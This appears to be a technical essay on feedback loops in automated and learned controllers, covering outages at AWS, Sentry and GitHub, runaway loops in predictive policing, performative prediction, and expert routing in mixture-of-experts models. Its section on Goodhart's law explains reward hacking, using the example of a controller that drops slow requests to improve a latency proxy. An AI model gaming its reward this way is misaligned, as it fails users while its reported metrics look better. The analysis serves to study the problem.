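Late on 19 October 2025, a software error removed the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on, in AWS's Northern Virginia region. Engineers restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m., but other services were still failing hours later. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes two feedback loops during that time, both in conventional automation rather than learned controllers.

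The first loop affected EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines. A management system holds a lease on every physical server and renews it through a check every few minutes. A server without a lease cannot accept new virtual machines. The checks depended on the DynamoDB database, so leases gradually expired while it was unreachable. When the database came back, the management system had so many leases to restore that its attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS, which calls this "congestive collapse", had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14 a.m., after trying several other measures, engineers restricted incoming work and began restarting some of the management machines, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 a.m. every server had a lease again.

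This was a metastable failure because the collapse continued for almost two hours after the database recovered. It worked like a retry storm, except that the repeated work came from inside AWS. Virtual machines already running were unaffected, but customers who tried to start new ones got insufficient-capacity errors.

The second loop involved load balancers, which spread traffic across machines. Clearing the lease problem left a backlog of network settings, so new virtual machines went into service before they had working connections. Their health checks alternated between failing and passing, although the machines were sound. The automation removed machines from service after each failure and returned them after each success. These constant changes overloaded the health-check system and delayed its checks, and the delays triggered an automatic failover that took more working capacity out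 of service. Some customers' remaining machines could not carry the load.

Engineers ended the connection errors by switching off the automatic failover at 9:36 a.m. Network settings did not reach new machines at normal speed until 10:36 a.m., so the original disturbance was still present when the engineers broke the loop. It is therefore unclear from AWS's account whether the loop would have continued after the disturbance ended. AWS has since announced a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove through failover.

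### How Sentry's router excluded every region

Sentry, which makes error-tracking software, had a similar failure with a router for language model calls. Its AI debugging agent, Seer, uses a Gemini model that Google hosts in several European regions. Sentry pays for reserved capacity in one of these regions and was using only about 12% of it. In the other regions, Sentry gets capacity only when Google has some to spare.

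*Seer fixes Seer* (Dubey, 2026) describes a hand-written rule that temporarily excluded any region that produced six failures within a short period. The rule was meant to save time, because a failed call typically takes two to four seconds to return and one debugging session can make 50 to 100 calls. But it didn't account for how many calls succeeded, so it treated six failures in ten calls, which is a serious fault, the same as six in 1,000, which is a failure rate of 0.6%.

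On 21 February 2026, the model became intermittently unavailable in the reserved region. Most calls there still succeeded, but six failures were enough to exclude it. All its traffic moved to the other regions, which could not handle the full load and began rejecting calls. These rejections also counted as failures, so the rule excluded those regions one after another. Within minutes, no European region was left to call, and 80–90% of requests for AI summaries of errors failed.

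Sentry's engineers had exempted the reserved region in the American deployment but had forgotten to do so in the European one. Once they added the exemption, failures returned to their usual level within minutes. Sentry also plans to replace the count with a failure rate.

Each exclusion increased the load on the remaining regions, so the rule turned a small fault into an almost complete outage. It is unclear whether the failure was metastable, because Dubey does not say when Google's fault ended.

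### Whether learning raises the risk

The studies above did not test a learned controller during a collapse, so any claim about whether learning makes these failures more likely or harder to escape is an inference from how the failures work. The argument that learning has these effects rests on three premises.

Collapses are rare in a controller's training data. Huang and colleagues found only 21 among hundreds of incident reports, and those reports already covered unusual events. Bronson and colleagues call metastable failures outliers because "nothing in the past points to their possibility". Meta's traffic forecaster learns from about four days of data at a time, which would almost never include a collapse. A controller trained on such data has to extrapolate when a collapse occurs.

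Simulated training could supply the missing examples, but only if the simulator includes the feedback loop. If simulated clients never resend requests, every overload in training ends when the surge that caused it ends, and the policy can learn that waiting is safe. Autopilot's developers, however, had no reliable way to predict how users would react.

Exploration can trigger an overload. The nearest evidence is a load test at Twitter, which Huang and colleagues describe from inside the company. Engineers deliberately raised the load on a core service on a busy day. As queues grew, the software spent more time reclaiming unused memory, which slowed its work and made the queues grow further. Engineers had to shed load repeatedly before the success rate stopped falling, and it stayed below its objective for many minutes. An exploring controller continually runs similar tests, though usually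 much milder ones.

Suppose a controller in the retry model experimentally cuts the server's capacity from 35 to 20 messages per step. The service recovers if the controller restores the capacity after ten steps, but if it waits for twelve, the backlog keeps growing even at 35. The controller may also learn incorrectly from the trial. Autothrottle's learner evaluates each minute separately, so it would attribute the continuing overload to the later, sensible settings. Short, small trials reduce this danger, and hand-tuning also involves experiments, so the problem matters most for controllers that explore widely on live traffic.

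Signals can mislead during a collapse. The server in the retry storm handles more messages per step than it did when healthy, so a controller that reads total throughput registers an improvement. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe a case in which an air-conditioning failure made a server overheat. A temperature controller put the server to sleep, but a load balancer treated it as idle and sent it more work, which kept it hot. At the gaming platform, a missing signal could mean either a crashed server or a busy one.

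Misleading signals also affect conventional automation, as these examples show, but learning could make the problem harder to spot. In normal operation, a service that completes more messages is usually doing more useful work. A policy trained on records from such periods can come to rely on that relationship without anyone having written it down, so engineers may overlook it when they look for assumptions that fail in a collapse.

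A fourth influence comes more from optimisation than from learning. A controller rewarded for using fewer servers will tend to remove spare capacity. If it reduced the server in the retry example from 35 to 32 places per step, a backlog of 100 would take 50 steps to clear instead of 20, leaving more time for a second surge to arrive before the backlog cleared. A hand-written rule with an equally ambitious target would create the same risk.

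Learning could plausibly also help. Operators used load shedding, turning away part of the traffic, in over half of the failures that Huang and colleagues studied. People often find it hard to judge how much to shed, which prolongs outages. In the example from Alvaro and colleagues, cutting traffic from 9.5 to 8 requests per second let the system recover quickly instead of staying stuck. A policy trained on thousands of simulated retry storms could learn to make such a cut early, before the backlog grows. Models like theirs could generate these storms with little computation.

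For this to work, the reward has to count useful answers, because a reward for total throughput would favour the collapse. It also has to give later steps enough weight, because any penalty for rejecting requests comes immediately, while the benefit comes only once the queue has cleared. The policy must also be able to turn traffic away, which neither Autothrottle's learner nor an ordinary autoscaler can do. During the retry storm, a controller that can only add capacity would need enough for more than 60 messages per step, and later more than 90, to serve the same 30 requests.

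## How a controller's own decisions distort its training data

The loops described so far run through live signals and act within seconds or hours. Retraining creates a slower loop. The controller's decisions shape the data that engineers use to train the next version, which then makes the next decisions. Each cycle may take a day or several months, and every live signal can look normal throughout.

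A controller's decisions distort its training data through selective observation, because the controller collects data on outcomes only where it sent the resource. For example, if it limits a job to two processors, the data won't show how many more the job could have used.

The clearest studies of this loop concern police patrols and the inner workings of language models, so applying their results to autoscalers is an inference.

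### One extra record

Suppose two districts have the same number of incidents, but past records show 11 in the first and 10 in the second. Each day, one patrol goes to the district with more recorded incidents, and it records one incident wherever it goes. After 100 days, the first district has 111 recorded incidents and the second still has 10.

The first district now appears to have eleven times as many incidents, only because it started with one more record. The true rate in the second district had no effect, and the totals would still be 111 and 10 if a patrol there would have recorded three incidents a day. Checking the forecast against new data doesn't help, because every new record comes from the first district, which matches the forecast.

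This rule is hand-written, but a learned model refit to the counts every night would behave the same way if the patrol always followed its top prediction.

### Predictive policing

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied a less rigid version in which the patrol's destination depends on chance. An urn contains one ball for each recorded incident, red for district A and black for district B. A random draw decides where the patrol goes, so a district with 60% of the records has a 60% chance of getting it. The drawn ball then returns to the urn, and if the patrol finds an incident, another ball of the same colour goes in.

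If the incident rates are equal, the share of red balls eventually settles at a random value. With 11 red and 10 black balls at the start, this value follows the Beta(11, 10) distribution, so it averages 52% and usually lies between about 30% and 75%. The steady share reflects only the starting records and the luck of the early draws, but an observer might mistake it for evidence about the districts.

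If the rates differ, the chance that the next new ball is red is:

n_A·λ_A / (n_A·λ_A + n_B·λ_B)

Ensign and colleagues model patrol allocation as an urn in which each district has n balls, representing its recorded incidents. If λ is the chance that a visit to a district finds an incident, district A's correct share of new records would be λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B). Its actual share also depends on n, so the existing records distort the new ones. They prove that the district with the higher rate eventually gets every patrol, even if the rates are 11% and 10%.

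The proof does not establish how long this takes. In this urn, the smaller count grows roughly as the larger count to the power 10/11. Starting from equal counts, the larger one would have to grow by a factor of about 31 billion before its district received 90% of patrols. In any real city, the starting records and early luck would matter far more than such a small difference in rates.

The process is faster when the differences between regions are larger and when the model discards old data sooner. Ensign and colleagues simulated two regions of Oakland, California, and gave each record a 1% chance of disappearing each day, to imitate a model trained on recent data. One region started with 609 recorded drug incidents and the other with 7, although estimated drug use was only about 1.6 times as high in the first. Within 1,000 simulated days, the first region was receiving essentially all the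 patrols, compared with the 61% that the estimated rates justified.

Residents also report incidents, regardless of where the patrols are. These reports weaken the loop but don't remove it. The table applies the paper's formula to the two Oakland regions with the most records, assuming that residents report incidents at the true rate. The correct share for the first region is 57%.

| Weight given to residents' reports | Long-run share of patrols for the first region |
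|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 20% | 68% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 100% | 57% |

Ensign and colleagues propose correcting the data by discarding a larger share of the records from places that get more patrols. If patrols go to district A 90% of the time and district B 10% of the time, the police drop 90% of the incidents they discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. If both districts have the same incident rate λ, A then adds an average of 0.9 × λ × 0.1 = 0.09λ records per day, and B adds the same number, 0.1 × λ × 0.9.

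They also tested this on PredPol, a commercial program that learns from incident records by fitting a model of earthquake aftershocks to them. In repeated one-year simulations, its allocations varied wildly from run to run and did not settle at the correct shares. When the researchers filtered its input in this way, which requires no change to the program, the allocations were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct shares.

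These simulations used two regions. The correction relies on patrols finding incidents at the true rate once they arrive. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that crime reporting is skewed by area and type of crime. If officers discover a larger share of incidents in one region than in the other, the correction accounts for the number of visits but leaves that bias in the data.

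### When a decision changes the behaviour itself

In the patrol example, the records change but the rate of incidents stays the same. A controller can also change the behaviour it predicts. If it forecasts heavy demand for a service and allocates more capacity, the service may get faster and people may use it more, so the forecast can help cause that demand.

*Performative Prediction* (2020), by Perdomo and colleagues, provides a framework for both situations. A prediction is performative if the choice of model affects the distribution of the data that follow. Let θ stand for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data once that model is in use. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data it brings about:

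PR(θ) = average of loss(z; θ) over data z from D(θ)

An optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all models. A stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data it produced, so retraining on those data returns the same model. Always patrolling the first district is stable.

Suppose a controller offers capacity θ, and demand is 60 + 0.5θ because better service attracts users. The loss is (demand − θ)² + 20θ, which penalises a mismatch and charges for capacity. For any fixed demand, the best capacity is the demand minus 10. Each retraining treats the latest recorded demand as fixed:

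| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 60 | 80 | 90 | 95 | 100 |
| Resulting demand | 90 | 100 | 105 | 107.5 | 110 |
| Loss | 2,100 | 2,000 | 2,025 | 2,056 | 2,100 |

The optimal capacity is 80. Retraining reaches it in the first round, then moves past it and ends at the stable value of 100, where the loss is as high as at the start. At 80, the recorded demand is 100, and a capacity of 90 looks better for that demand. The records cannot show that raising the capacity will also raise demand.

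In this example the distance to 100 halves in each round, because one unit of capacity attracts half a unit of demand. If it attracted more than one unit, each round would move further from 100. *Performative Prediction* proves more generally that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth, the loss is strongly convex (it curves upwards everywhere, so it has a single minimum), and the data changes little enough when the model changes. If any of these conditions is missing, retraining can fail to converge.

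Even when retraining converges, the resulting model may perform poorly. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) states that in general neither stability nor optimality implies the other. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, point out that a stable model can be far from optimal. They give conditions under which performative risk is convex, so that an algorithm can minimise it directly. Doing so requires some knowledge of how the model changes the data, and getting that knowledge may mean deploying models that look worse on current records.

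The first convergence result assumed that each retraining uses the full distribution of data. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) relaxed this assumption by considering samples that arrive one at a time, so the learner must choose between deploying an update and collecting more data under the current model. Deploying too often can shift the data enough to hinder convergence. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) assumes that the data depend on a model's predictions instead of its parameters. This suits neural networks better because two networks with very different parameters can make the same predictions.

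### Favoured experts inside language models

Many large language models contain a similar loop, in which the resource is computation. These mixture-of-experts models have layers made up of many subnetworks, called experts. For each token (a word or part of a word), a learned gate scores the experts and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 384 such experts per layer and uses six of them for each token, so the others learn nothing from that token.

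Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, found that their gate tended to settle on the same few experts. Those experts trained faster, which made them better choices, so the gate selected them even more. The neglected experts might have become just as good with the same training. This loop occurs within a single training run, so it repeats much faster than one that depends on periodic retraining.

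Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, shows how such favouritism can take hold. In his model of two experts, each selection raises an expert's score with strength a, and scores decay at rate γ. A temperature T sets how evenly the gate spreads tokens when the scores differ. Balance is stable only if:

a < 2γT

With γ = 0.1 and T = 1, the limit is 0.2. At a = 0.3, the balanced state is unstable, and the tokens end up split about 93% to 7%. Either expert can get the larger share, and the imbalance persists after the small difference that started it disappears. The model leaves out most of real training, though Kiselev saw comparable behaviour in very small networks.

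A neglected expert can also take a long time to recover. *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Xu, Deng and Zeng, 2026) analyses how gradient training changes the gate's probabilities. With two experts and a steady advantage for the neglected one, the recovery time is inversely proportional to that expert's starting probability, so an expert that starts at 0.1% needs about ten times as long as one that starts at 1%. In a simplified model where the experts also learn, the paper proves that the gate never shuts out an expert permanently, but the neglect can last for a long time during training.

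The usual remedy is a balancing loss, an extra penalty for uneven use. A common form is α × Σ f·P, summed over the experts, where f is the number of tokens an expert receives divided by an even share, P is the gate's average score for that expert, and α sets the strength of the penalty. For two experts with equal use and average scores of 0.5, the sum is 1. If one receives 90% of the tokens and has an average score of 0.8, the sum is 1.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 1.48. Training can reduce the penalty by lowering the overloaded expert's score, but that may conflict with the model's main task of predicting text.

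Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, replaced the penalty with a bias for each expert, which the gate adds to that expert's score when selecting experts. After each training batch, the bias rises by a fixed amount u if the expert received fewer tokens than average and falls by u if it received more. The bias affects which experts the gate selects but not how much weight their outputs get.

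| Model and method | Excess load on the busiest expert | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, balancing loss | 72% | 9.56 |
| 1 billion parameters, bias adjustment | 4% | 9.50 |
| 3 billion parameters, balancing loss | 52% | 7.97 |
| 3 billion parameters, bias adjustment | 4% | 7.92 |

The load became much more even, while text prediction improved only slightly. The adjustment is itself a hand-written negative-feedback controller, with gain u and a lag of one batch. Choosing the gain involves the usual tradeoff between stability and speed. At u = 0.01 the biases fluctuated late in training, and at 0.0001 they adapted too slowly early on, so the researchers chose 0.001.

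Several recent models use both methods. According to *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), DeepSeek found bias adjustment insufficient by itself and got better results by adding a balancing loss with a low weight. DeepSeek-V4 keeps u at 0.001 and uses the loss, with a weight of 0.0001, to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text sequence. The model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a loss weight five times as high and gradually reduces u to zero late in training, because its developers thought that constant adjustment did harm once the routing had mostly settled. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026), a single-author survey written with AI assistance, reports that Qwen3, a Chinese model family from 2025, instead balances expert use across the global batch.

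Even with balancing, DeepSeek's developers saw sudden jumps in the training loss. They traced these to extreme values in the expert layers, which routing seemed to make worse. They found that training became more stable when the gate chose experts using an older copy of the model's parameters. Added lag is not usually helpful, but it may help here because an update can no longer change the routing immediately. The developers say they do not fully understand why it works.

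Equal use is a reasonable target for experts because they start out nearly interchangeable, but it would be a poor target for districts with different incident rates or AI models of different ability, where the controller has to learn which options should get more.

### A loop that converged

*RouteNLP* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a retraining loop that improved over several rounds. The system is a learned router for four AI models whose prices differ by a factor of about 800. It sends each query to the cheapest model it predicts will be good enough, then moves the query up to the next model if the answer is too uncertain.

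After each round, the system groups the queries that moved up to more expensive models and selects large groups in which the cheaper models did badly. The most expensive model answers examples from these groups, and the cheaper models train on those answers. The system then retrains the router and recalibrates its uncertainty thresholds. Cost and quality in the table are relative to sending every query to the most expensive model.

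| Round | Cost | Quality | Queries handled by the two cheapest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.203 | 0.961 | 68% |
| 1 | 0.178 | 0.964 | 74% |
| 2 | 0.163 | 0.969 | 79% |
| 3 | 0.159 | 0.971 | 81% |

Each round reduced the cost by less than the one before, and the process stopped when the cost changed by less than 0.005. Training on the same amount of randomly chosen data reduced the cost to 0.184, so extra training alone accounted for over 40% of the reduction, and targeting the failures accounted for the rest.

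In RouteNLP, Guo and colleagues avoided selective observation by running every training query on all four models, so the router also learned from the results of choices it would not have made. They ran the loop on benchmark data instead of production logs. The loop's convergence therefore doesn't show that a router trained only on the outcomes of its own choices would converge to a good result. Some selection remained, because the failure log included only queries escalated to a more expensive model and so omitted wrong answers that a cheap model gave with high confidence.

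The average quality figure of 0.971 combines automatic scores, such as accuracy and similarity to a reference text. Similar scores also supplied the router's training labels, so a fault they do not detect could persist through every round. Any router trained on faulty quality scores faces this risk. Human experts compared 200 answers in each of two writing tasks with the most expensive model's answers. They judged 74.5% to be as good or better but about 8–9% to be substantially worse, which the average does not show.

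An eight-week pilot in a company's customer service division handled about 5,000 queries a day. Guo and colleagues report that it cut costs by 58% compared with always using the most expensive model. In an audit of 500 answers, experts found 13 (2.6%) unacceptable, compared with a baseline of 1.8%. With so few unacceptable answers, the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, it means about 40 more unacceptable answers a day. The abstract also lists a drop in P99 latency from 1,847 to 387 milliseconds as a result of the pilot, but according to the main text, these figures come from a queueing simulation.

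The pilot shows that the router can work on live queries at much lower cost. However, it was a shadow deployment that routed only part of the traffic, and customers were not randomly assigned to it, so it gives only weak evidence about how the router affects customers. It also did not test the retraining loop, which ran elsewhere.

### Exploring, reweighting and holding decisions back

Random exploration gives the controller data about options it would otherwise ignore. Suppose the patrol in the first example chooses a district at random on one day in ten. The first district then gets about 95 of every 100 visits and the second gets about 5. The new records have the same split, so exploration alone does not correct the counts.

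Reweighting corrects the distortion by dividing each record by the chance of observing it. Here 95/0.95 and 5/0.05 both equal 100, so the two districts correctly appear equal. Statisticians call this Horvitz–Thompson estimation. Ensign and colleagues proposed a version that filters the data by discarding records instead of weighting them.

The main drawback of reweighting is noise. If one visit in ten finds an incident, it takes about 900 visits to estimate the second district's rate with a standard error of one percentage point. With visits on 5% of days, that would take 49 years. A router that handles 1,000 requests per second and explores at the same rate would collect 900 observations in 18 seconds. Exploration is therefore far more practical for many computing tasks than for policing, provided the outcomes arrive quickly and one request does not affect the next.

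The filter also discards most of the records when patrols are very uneven. With patrols split 90% to 10%, it keeps only 18% of the records, and at 99% to 1% it keeps about 2%. Weighting keeps them all, but at 99% to 1% each record from the less-patrolled district counts as 100, which makes the estimates noisy. Engineers can cap the weights to reduce this noise, but doing so brings back some of the original bias.

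Reweighting also requires the system to log the probability of each choice when it makes the decision. The fixed patrol rule gives the second district a probability of zero, so there are no records from that district to reweight. Reweighting alone also cannot solve the capacity example, where demand responds to the controller, because the reweighted records would still describe how users behaved under the old capacity.

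Exploration also gives some users a choice that the controller predicts will be worse. On a busy service, a bad trial can start an overload that continues after the trial ends. After its initial random phase, Autothrottle's learner limits this risk by trying only neighbouring settings, but those trials provide little information about settings further away.

A controller that chooses between AI models can often observe the alternatives more safely by copying a request to every model and showing the user only one answer. At RouteNLP's prices, running all four models costs about 11% more than running the most expensive one, but roughly seven times as much as a normally routed query. Replacing normal routing with this method for 1% of queries would raise the total bill by about 6%. The method does not work for a patrol, which can only be in one place, or for server capacity, where the extra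 load would change the result.

Operators can also keep a share of decisions outside the controller, for example by letting a fixed rule handle 5% of requests. The learned controller's decisions do not determine what those records contain, so they serve the same purpose as residents' reports in the policing model. The Oakland figures suggest that mixing a small share of outside data into the rest is not enough, since giving residents' reports a 10% weight still left the first region with 78% of patrols when 57% was correct. Analysing the held-out records separately or giving them extra weight is better.

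If the fixed rule costs twice as much per request as the learned controller, holding out 5% of requests adds 5% to the bill. If both groups share servers and the learned controller overloads them, the held-out requests slow down too, and a comparison between the groups will underestimate the harm.

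## When the signal is not the goal

A controller that is stable, avoids overload and learns from sound data can still fail because it relies on the wrong measure. Operators want fast, correct answers at a reasonable cost, but their controllers use proxy signals such as CPU use, queue lengths or an automated grader's scores.

Three tests help to judge a proxy signal:

- Does it predict the goal early enough for the controller to act?
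- Does adding the resource move it?
- Does it cover every part of the system that can fail?

A signal that passes one test may still fail the others. Queue length may give early warning and fall when servers are added, but it can't be used to detect a fault that makes servers return wrong answers quickly.

### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

The second test is closely related to Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Suppose a service has always answered quickly when CPU use was low. A controller could keep CPU use low by having each copy of the service accept fewer requests at once. The other requests would then wait to be accepted, and low CPU use would no longer mean fast answers.

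Reward hacking is a narrower idea, for controllers that maximise a reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues defined it formally in 2022, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Let J(π) be the average return of policy π under the true reward, and J′(π) its return under the proxy reward. The proxy is hackable if two available policies, A and B, satisfy:

J′(A) < J′(B) and J(A) > J(B)

Switching policies can improve the proxy while lowering the true return. Suppose the proxy is the P99 latency of completed requests, and the goal is the share of all requests answered within 200 milliseconds. Policy A answers every request, with a P99 of 190 milliseconds. Policy B drops the slowest 10% and has a P99 of 150 milliseconds. B scores better on the proxy, although it fails one request in ten. When an SLO is one term of a reward, the controller can also violate it in exchange for savings, which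 is an argument for making the SLO a separate limit.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all policies, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is hackable unless it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant. Useful exceptions exist when the set of policies is finite, so limiting what a controller can do may make an imperfect proxy safer.

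A hand-written autoscaler does not search for ways to raise a reward, so its failures with a bad signal are not reward hacking in this sense. But a learned controller rewarded on the same signal would miss the same failures, and training could push it towards them. This is an inference, since the three production cases below all involve hand-written rules.

### Why YouTube stopped balancing CPU use

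Google used to distribute requests among the copies of a service based on CPU use. The method, weighted round robin, gives each copy a share of requests proportional to its recent request rate divided by its recent CPU use, so that all copies end up about equally busy. In *Load is not what you should balance*, Wydrowski, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) trace persistent violations of service-level objectives at YouTube to uneven load under this method and describe its replacement, Prequal.

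Equalizing CPU use across copies of a program can still leave some requests slow, because each copy shares its machine with other programs. A copy has a guaranteed part of the machine's CPU and can borrow more when the other programs leave some idle. Suppose each of 100 copies has a guarantee of 40%, and a surge raises average use to 44%. On 98 machines, there is idle CPU to borrow. On the other two, different programs are using the remaining 60%, so the system slows the copies that exceed their guarantee. The excess work on those two machines is only about 0.18% of the total load, but it can delay every request they handle. Those requests are 2% of the total, enough to raise P99 latency.

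One-minute averages hid how often such bursts occurred. The copies of YouTube's homepage service all stayed within their guarantees when measured by the minute, but per-second measurements showed that they often exceeded those guarantees at busy times, with peaks of around twice the guarantee. A copy that runs at 200% of its guarantee for one second and at 60% for the other 59 averages only 62%.

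Shorter windows would reveal the bursts, but CPU use has to be averaged over some period to mean anything, so it always measures past use. It also doesn't capture other causes of delay, such as contention for memory bandwidth.

Prequal uses two signals. The first is the number of requests in flight, meaning those a copy has received but not finished. A copy can report this number exactly at any moment, and it gives early warning because those requests are work still to be done. The second is an estimate of latency, the median time taken by recent requests that arrived when the copy had about as many others in flight as it does now.

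The router polls randomly chosen copies for their latency and number of requests in flight, and keeps up to 16 recent replies. It treats a copy as "hot" if its number of requests in flight is high compared with the rest, for example in the top quarter. It then picks the copy with the lowest latency among those that are not hot, or the one with the fewest requests in flight if all are hot. Random sampling keeps routers from all choosing the same copy, and each router adds its own new requests to the in-flight counts it holds. Engineers wrote this rule by hand, and the way it combines the signals matters, since requests in flight alone worked better in tests than any weighted sum of the two.

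Wydrowski and colleagues switched a small part of the homepage's live traffic to Prequal. Peak requests in flight fell from about 225 per copy to about 50, and tail latency fell by 40–50%. Occasional error-rate spikes of 0.01–0.1% almost disappeared. Median latency fell less, though the paper reports the drop as 10–20% in one place and 5–10% in another.

A separate test on 100 servers shows the difference more clearly. The researchers raised the load in steps, from 75% of the guaranteed CPU to 174%, and ran both methods at each step.

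| Load relative to guaranteed CPU | Weighted round robin | Prequal |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 93% | P99.9 about 325 ms | P99.9 about 325 ms |
| 103% | P99.9 at the 5-second timeout | Almost no change |
| 127% | P99 also at the timeout | P99.9 about 350 ms |
| 174% | Over a quarter of requests fail | No errors, P99.9 about 700 ms |

Weighted round robin, the older method, kept CPU use much more even than Prequal did throughout. It met its own target almost perfectly but served users worse. Prequal's advantage depends on some machines having idle CPU, because it works by moving requests to them.

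### Servers that fail fast and look idle

Latency and the number of requests in flight can also mislead a router. A misconfigured server may return errors almost instantly. Because it finishes requests sooner than a healthy server, it appears to have spare capacity, and the router sends it more. Wydrowski and colleagues call this sinkholing.

A server that fails requests quickly can attract a large share of traffic. Suppose a healthy request takes 100 milliseconds, and one of 100 servers fails 99% of its requests after 1 millisecond. Its average request takes about 2 milliseconds, so a router that equalises the number of requests in flight on each server sends it about 50 times as many requests as any other. That is roughly a third of all traffic, and nearly all of those requests fail. If the router had used no signals and divided requests evenly, only about 1% would have failed.

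This signal fails the second test in an unusual way, because sending the broken server more work barely raises its reading. Prequal includes rules to avoid such servers, but the paper doesn't give the details. Any such rule has to compare errors with successes, which the failure count that Dubey describes at Sentry does not do.

### An autoscaler pinned at its ceiling

Sentry's *How one quadratic webhook handler pinned our autoscaler at its ceiling* describes another autoscaler problem, in a service that answers requests from the company's other systems. The service normally ran about 32 copies, but one day it ran 256, the most its settings allowed, for hours. Outside traffic had only doubled, so a proportional increase would have brought it to about 64.

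The autoscaler had five hand-set targets and added copies when any one of them was exceeded. One target was for the 95th percentile of how busy the server processes were, which was very high even though average CPU use was low and requests were not slow. Raising that target by 15% made no difference.

When a colleague asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to explain the flaw, Claude compared the service to a lemonade stand that hires more helpers whenever the busiest one looks busy. Hiring doesn't help a helper who is stuck with a difficult customer, so the stand keeps hiring. The post concludes that a P95 target of this kind "can never be satisfied".

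That is true of a maximum but not of P95. If one process is permanently busy, the maximum stays high however many others the autoscaler adds. P95 falls once no more than 5% of the processes are busy. Assuming one process per copy and a fixed number that stay busy, the service needs the following number of copies before each percentile falls:

| Permanently busy copies | Total at which P95 falls | Total at which P75 falls |
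|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 8 |
| 5 | 100 | 20 |
| 10 | 200 | 40 |
| 13 | 260 | 52 |

With 12 busy copies, the autoscaler would stop at 240. With 13, it would need about 260, just above Sentry's ceiling, so the target would look impossible to meet. The claim could also hold for P95 if the share of busy copies stayed constant as the service grew. For example, if 6% of copies were always busy starting up, adding more would never bring P95 down. The post does not give the number of busy processes, so it is unclear which explanation is closer to the truth.

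Removing copies slowly made the problem worse. At the rates given in the explanation, the autoscaler added four copies every 90 seconds but removed only two every 150 seconds, after a five-minute wait. Going from 32 copies to 256 would take 84 minutes, and returning to 32 would take almost five hours.

The explanation recommends scaling on the average instead. An average falls as the autoscaler adds copies, so it passes the second test more easily, but it can hide a few overloaded copies and the slow requests on them. The percentile that suits an SLO because it exposes the worst cases may therefore be a poor signal for an autoscaler if extra copies cannot help those cases. Sentry's engineer compromised by using P75 with a slightly lower target, and also allowed each copy more requests per second. The service then scaled down more often with little change in latency, but it still ran near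 its ceiling during the weekly traffic peak.

The remaining demand came from bugs in Sentry's connection to GitLab, a platform where companies store code. A feature about four years old had mistakenly attached more than 2,000 customer installations to one shared record. In mid-September, a fix to another feature made GitLab send automatic notifications for all the projects under that record. The third bug was a lookup whose work grew with the square of the number of installations. Together, the three bugs could turn one notification into millions of internal calls (2,000 squared is 4 million).

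These calls were hard to find because the total number of calls looked flat. A breakdown by type showed that one fairly resource-intensive kind had increased about tenfold within a week. If such a call had made up 1% of the total, a tenfold rise would have increased the total by only 9%. After a colleague fixed the code, the service returned almost to its normal size and stayed there through the following week.

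The autoscaler was therefore responding partly to real but useless work. Better percentiles could only reduce the excess, because none of the five signals distinguished useful calls from those caused by a bug. Deleting a target that looked impossible to meet might have turned a costly fault into an outage.

### A scaling rule that watched the wrong process

GitHub (2026) reports that in its outage of 17 August 2026, a sidecar reached its limit on simultaneous requests during a new peak in traffic. A sidecar is a helper process that runs beside each copy of a service and handles its network traffic. The autoscaler's policy monitored the service but not the sidecar's limits, so it added too little capacity.

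The fault spread to four load-balancing machines, which ran out of network capacity, and then to the shared system that checks users' identities. At the peak, about 20% of web and API requests and about half of some kinds of download failed. The incident lasted 7 hours and 47 minutes. Most services had recovered after about three hours, but the one that issues access tokens for Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, took over four hours longer. A bug in a popular code editor made it resend failed requests, and traffic to the token service rose from 7,000–9,000 requests per second to 70,000–100,000.

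A coverage failure can even push a controller the wrong way. Suppose that in each of ten copies, the service uses 1.2 of its four processor cores and the sidecar uses all of its half core. Total use is 1.7 of 4.5 cores, or 38%. With a target of 50%, the Kubernetes formula gives 10 × 38/50 = 7.6, rounded up to eight, so the autoscaler removes two copies. The remaining sidecars, already at their limit, must each carry 25% more traffic. GitHub's limit was on simultaneous requests rather than CPU, and GitHub did not report that the autoscaler removed any copies.

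In its availability report for August, GitHub (2026) said the core weakness was the sidecar's failure to scale, together with the retries. Eleven days earlier, sidecars had also run short of CPU and memory in an outage of GitHub's automation service, after a routine software update briefly reduced capacity. GitHub has since said it will include sidecars in its scaling policies and check their limits across the affected services.

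A service can also run out of capacity while its CPU use is low. Hochstein (2026), in *GitHub, autoscaling, and the component substitution fallacy*, describes a service with a fixed number of threads, each of which handles one request at a time. If another system responds slowly, every thread may end up waiting. The service then can't accept more work, but waiting uses almost no CPU. This happened in 2021 at Slack, the workplace messaging company, whose autoscaler had an additional rule that added capacity based on the number of busy threads.

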